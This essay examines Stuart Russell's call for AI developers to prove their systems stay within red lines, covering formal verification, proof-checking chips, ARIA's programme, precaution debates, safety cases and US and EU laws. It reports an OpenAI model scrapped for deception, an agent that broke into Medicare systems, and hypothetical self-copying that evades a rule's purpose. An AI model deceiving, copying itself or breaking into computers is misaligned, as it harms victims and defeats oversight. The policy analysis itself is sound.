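The forecast about finding proofs has held up well for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. The first seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines, although machine-written proofs may use more lines to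 prove the same thing.

The Russian technology site OpenNET describes the method in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs the tests had missed. These proofs concern code for RISC-V, a relatively uncommon processor design, but the method is not limited to it. Leip (2026) reports a proof covering a complete program for the x86 processors found in most PCs, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

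Such results greatly reduce the problem of scale for conventional software but do not solve it for neural networks, because the verified libraries are ordinary code. They also do not supply the missing specifications. "The program never crashes" has a precise meaning that applies to thousands of programs, but no similar specification exists for weapons advice. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce. Dickson predicted much the same in 2024, accepting that AI would help with proving but seeing little evidence that it would soon help with the earlier steps.

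Tegmark and Omohundro propose a more radical way around the size of neural networks: deploying something else. They find language models "far too messy" for easy verification and expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. An AI would learn a skill, other tools would extract the algorithm from its parameters and rewrite it as ordinary code, and a prover would verify the code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes doing this for a small network that had learned to add. The resulting proof covers all numbers, including those absent from the training data. But addition has an obvious specification, unlike holding a useful conversation. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies would have a strong reason to keep using neural networks.

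### Chips that run only proven programs

A safety proof offers no protection if people can run a different program. Russell suggested to the Senate that hardware might one day refuse to run software that has not been proved safe. This builds on proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. The owner of a machine publishes a safety policy, and a programmer delivers software with a proof that it obeys the policy. The machine checks the proof before running the software, so the owner does not have to trust the programmer. If someone alters the program on the way, the machine rejects it unless the proof still shows that it obeys the policy.

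Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into the processors that run AI. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof of compliance. This could in principle control open-weight models even after people have downloaded them. A criminal could still copy a model's file, but a compliant chip would not run it without the proof.

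Chips already in use don't check whether software has the necessary proofs, and people can keep using those chips for years. Nearly all existing software lacks these proofs, so a chip that required them would reject it along with the dangerous models. Anyone who fine-tuned an open-weight model, even for a harmless purpose, would need a new proof. Omohundro acknowledges in the discussion of Dickson's essay that the risk is highest before all AI runs on proven infrastructure.

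Hardware can enforce a proof that a language model will never give weapons advice only after somebody has found a way to specify that requirement and prove that the model meets it. Better chips would not supply the specification. A processor running the model multiplies large tables of numbers, and the multiplications look alike whether the answer is about cooking or nerve gas.

### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

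The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on world models, specifications and checkable proofs, with £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions.

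In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof.

Prospects for the gatekeeper plan also worsened. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised plan from May, that timely international consensus on it has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann has good reason to start with cybersecurity, because in an earlier American defence project, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks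 by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried a crew. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity work as open.

This work could protect computers from AI systems that try to break into them, but it would not show that a particular AI system will never try, which is what Russell asked developers to show. Ammann recognises that as proving becomes automatic, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding research on how people can check those.

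### Russell on perfect alignment

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that its goals did not match what people wanted. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Russell called building machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what we want an unattainable goal. He compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family.

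Asking companies to prove that their systems are safe can be consistent even if perfect alignment is impossible. Perfect alignment would require a complete account of what people want, while a red line requires only a precise account of one thing they do not want. Russell's 2023 case for red lines started from the same admission that nobody can write that complete account.

The Midas problem remains even with a narrower rule. A system can satisfy the letter of a prohibition and defeat its purpose. For example, a system forbidden to copy itself could hire a person to make the copy. A proof would still show that the system had obeyed the rule as written.

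In the same remarks, Russell called for mandatory government certification of AI models before release and compared them with passenger aircraft, which may not fly without lengthy trials and a safety certificate. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that the failures most likely to destroy a large airliner have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, not to prove that it will never crash. Manufacturers show this by analyzing the design as well as running tests.

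## Who should bear the cost when safety cannot be shown

Aircraft makers can meet the standard their regulators set. If no AI developer can meet Russell's, developers would lose sales and their customers would lose the product under his rule, while the public would carry a risk that nobody has measured without it.

### The charge of a ban in disguise

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has opposed rules of this kind for more than a decade. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) contrasts the precautionary principle, under which nobody may release a technology until its makers have shown that it will do no harm, with permissionless innovation, under which people may experiment and the law deals with harms as they appear. Thierer favours the second approach because he thinks a policy designed around the worst case also prevents the best outcomes. He also objects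 that licences protect the companies that already hold them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strict precaution defeats itself. Bans also carry risks, such as medicines going undiscovered, so a rule against every unproved risk would forbid bans too. Sachs (2011) replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that shifting the burden of proof gives firms clear notice that they must research the risks of their products. Sunstein's point applies to red lines only indirectly. Nobody loses much if AI systems stop breaking into strangers' computers, but developers cannot yet separate that behaviour from useful systems, so they may have to withdraw the useful systems to prevent it.

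Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the developer should bear the burden. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter. They class licensing as a "nonproliferation" policy, one that tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They consider such policies hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread, and dangerous, because society would depend on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone.

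Their argument works well for fraud, where a person misuses the answer, but less well for the Medicare break-in. OpenAI was running that agent itself and nobody was misusing it, so the only other party able to prevent the harm was the victim.

The competitive objection came up in September 2023 at the CogX festival in London, where Russell repeated his call for red lines. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* that Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, feared that excessive rules would leave the country "dependent on China for our basic goods and services". Roeland Decorte, who runs a health start-up, complained that founders have no voice in the debate and doubted that regulators would ever know what is inside a particular algorithm.

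Decorte's doubt that regulators can inspect an algorithm supports Russell on one point, because the company that built the algorithm would then be best placed to supply the evidence. The worry about small firms is more serious, since much of the cost of demonstrating safety is the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the 2023 hearing, Hawley calls AI controlled by "one or two or three corporations" the true nightmare, and a rule that only those corporations could afford to satisfy would make that outcome more likely. Blumenthal said that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate, and he wanted individuals to be able to sue AI companies as a check.

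Russell told the senators that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, because Chinese laboratories were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. That reply is out of date, since Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. He could answer that a market rule applies to imports too, so a Chinese chatbot that gave weapons advice would have to leave the American market. But American developers could still become less competitive abroad, and a market rule does little about models that people download. In a December 2023 statement, Russell proposed requiring every copy of an open-source system to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down, but anyone able to alter the software could remove that code.

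### Russell's replies

Russell told the subcommittee that there is "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because AI that harms people "is simply not good AI". That may be true for society as a whole, but a model that helps a million programmers and one terrorist is still an excellent product for the programmers, who don't bear the harm from the attack. If safety and commercial success always coincided, nobody would need Russell's rules. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, argues more carefully that customers will pay for safety as they entrust AI with more critical work, but that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on this.

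Russell's comparison with restaurants, which need about ten permits and still open in large numbers, shows that licensing need not stifle an industry. It doesn't answer the objection that safety cannot be proved. To get their permits, restaurant owners have to meet conditions within any competent owner's reach, such as keeping the refrigerator cold enough, but they don't have to prove that no customer will ever fall ill.

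Russell's argument about recalls is better. At the hearing he estimated that investors were putting $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant way. That was about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match it with spending on safety. The threat of a recall would redirect some of the private money. A company that cannot sell its product until it has shown that a violation will not recur may go out of business, so it has a strong incentive to learn how its systems work or, failing that, to "redesign their systems so that they do understand how they work". At CogX he proposed adding a fine of 10% of annual revenue, which "puts the existential risk on the company".

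The incentive depends on companies believing the threat of withdrawal. If most chatbots crossed a red line in the same year, a government would have to withdraw products that hospitals, banks and its own departments use, or grant exemptions. Companies that expect exemptions have less reason to redesign their products.

A legal duty has one advantage over voluntary caution, which is that it binds every company and so removes the penalty for being careful, whatever standard lawmakers set. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* explains that investors would fire a chief executive who held back a system until the company could control it. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Russell interprets such remarks as "signaling to the government" that it should step in.

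Russell has since accepted that his rule would stop some development. At a briefing for the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, he said companies could comply by "not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". In a January 2026 interview, he said he wanted AGI to wait until scientists were convinced it was safe and the public broadly accepted it, but he did not want an outright ban. He added that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI, citing protein-folding software, a specialised AI whose makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

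This answers only part of the objection about lost benefits. Russell's 2023 rules cover every AI system on the market, including the language models that he told the Senate "do not constitute AGI". If applied strictly, his recall condition could also remove today's chatbots and coding assistants, and protein-folding software cannot replace them.

### What aircraft, medicines and reactors must show

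Russell compares AI with aircraft and medicines, and repeats the comparison in *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The comparison supports putting the burden on the provider, but not demanding certainty. For example, US rules require an endurance test of at least 150 hours for a new type of aircraft engine, a small fraction of its working life.

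A medicine may reach the market after trials on about 3,000 people. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval. Unlike a red line, drug approval also allows regulators to weigh harms against benefits, which is why they approve cancer drugs that make most patients ill.

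Medicines also show how expensive the burden can be. In *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) estimated a median cost of $985 million per medicine, including failed trials. Few start-ups can raise that much alone.

Russell explained what he means by proof in the essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, written after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Red Lines* (2025), a critical blog post, reproduces much of it. For nuclear plants, he means the calculated time between accidents, where the rules define an accident by physical events such as "core damage". For medicines, he counts statistical results with error bounds as proofs of safety. A regulator can question the assumptions behind such proofs, for example whether two tubes from the same manufacturer fail independently, or whether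 a trial on adults supports any conclusion about children.

By this account Russell wants "high-confidence statements", and the charge that he demands the impossible is much weaker. But the essay is inconsistent, because it also requires developers to ensure that violations "cannot occur" and expresses hope for proofs that a system will not cross a line "regardless of its input sequence". Nobody can currently prove that a chatbot will not give weapons advice, whatever its input. Russell has elsewhere accepted that different harms warrant different risk tolerances. That suggests a numerical limit for each line, stricter for weapons advice than for defamation, but his lists of red lines contain no such limits.

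*Red Lines* objects that nobody set out to build a safe aircraft. Inventors first had to find a combination of wings, controls and engine that would fly, and pilots died while others made it safe. That history is right, but early aircraft mostly killed people who had chosen to fly, whereas an engineered virus would kill people who had not chosen the risk. Its other example, the Boeing 737 MAX, is harder to answer. The US aviation regulator was short of staff and let Boeing's own employees do some of its inspection work. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had to prove the aircraft safe, as Russell recommends, but it was also helping to judge the evidence.

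The nuclear comparison has critics on both sides. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* blames much of the industry's cost on the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The principle sets no level at which a plant is safe enough, so regulators can keep tightening the rules. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) argues that the safety assessments are fundamentally implausible. A fixed numerical limit would protect AI developers from rules that keep getting tighter. But if Downer and Ramana are right, even reactor engineers cannot justify the tiny probabilities they report.

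### Evidence short of proof

Amodei took a middle position at the hearing, asking for safety tests before release and for funding to improve them. He compared the regulator's task to judging aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, and wanted requirements that could change as testers learned which tests were misleading. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published the same month, likewise proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance.

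A developer can organise its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the method is common in nuclear power and aviation, and recommends it for companies' own decisions and for regulators. In a safety case on self-replication, the developer might argue that an agent cannot read the file holding its parameters, that the network blocks transfers of a file that large, and that monitors would detect an attempt. The developer would support each claim with evidence, and a regulator could challenge the weakest one.

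Staged release adds evidence from use. The OECD describes precaution as gradual introduction with regular feedback to regulators, instead of a ban. A company might offer a model to a few customers, watch for violations and then expand. Under the 3/n limit on the violation rate, a first stage with no violations is still compatible with about 30 in a second stage ten times larger. A society might accept 30 defamatory answers, but 30 useful answers about making a pandemic virus could be catastrophic.

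Anthropic has tried something close to a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Later reviews show how much outside reviewers can add. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) then issued an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

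In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report covering models up to mid-July. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agrees, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards or training. It said the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited ability also weakens as models become more capable.

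A regulator's response to that review would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that misalignment is ruled out, Anthropic has failed, but if the regulator must show that the models are dangerous, it has no case, because the reviewer thinks the risk is low. The threshold also matters, since a rule that required only that the risk probably be low might allow the same models.

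OpenAI's decision to scrap the model planned as GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests is more encouraging for those who favour testing. Nobody needed a proof, because a single well-documented failure can justify holding a model back. The case shows that testing can catch a bad model, but it gives little evidence of how many bad models pass. OpenAI also made the decision itself, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

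### What legislatures chose

US states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. The table compares their laws with the EU's prohibitions and with two proposals that Hawley and Blumenthal made after the hearing.

| Measure | Red line for AI behaviour? | Who carries the burden? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Developer, to disclose | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
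| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Developer with over $500 million in annual revenue, to disclose | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No | Developer, with an outside auditor | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Mainly bans on uses | Authorities, to establish a violation | Evidence of the forbidden practice |
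| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, 2023 | No | Developer, to obtain a licence | Conditions set by an oversight body |
| Hawley-Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 bill | No | Developer, to take part in testing | Government tests before deployment |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York and California requirements, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits. A company whose model copied itself to someone else's server would still meet the disclosure rules if it had published a framework, followed it, and promptly reported the incident. It could keep selling the model. The Illinois audits will at least let someone outside the company regularly examine its evidence.

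The EU's AI Act comes closer to red lines because it bans practices such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that generate fake nude images of people. But authorities enforce these bans after finding a violation. The Act puts a burden more like the one Russell proposed on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, who must show before sale that their systems meet its requirements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

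Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill stayed closer to the testimony. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It sets no pass mark, so a company could comply even if its model did badly. California nearly adopted Russell's kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Russell supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

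New York's penalties are also far lower than Russell wanted. The state's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, while his proposed 10% of revenue would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU is much closer to his figure, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice.

New York's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups, which partly answers the objection about small firms. Evidence on the cost of compliance comes mainly from forecasts for the EU's rules for high-risk AI. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000. Much of the difference depends on whether a firm must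 set up a quality management system from scratch. Both estimates cover paperwork, testing and quality control, but not the cost of showing that a language model will never cross a red line.
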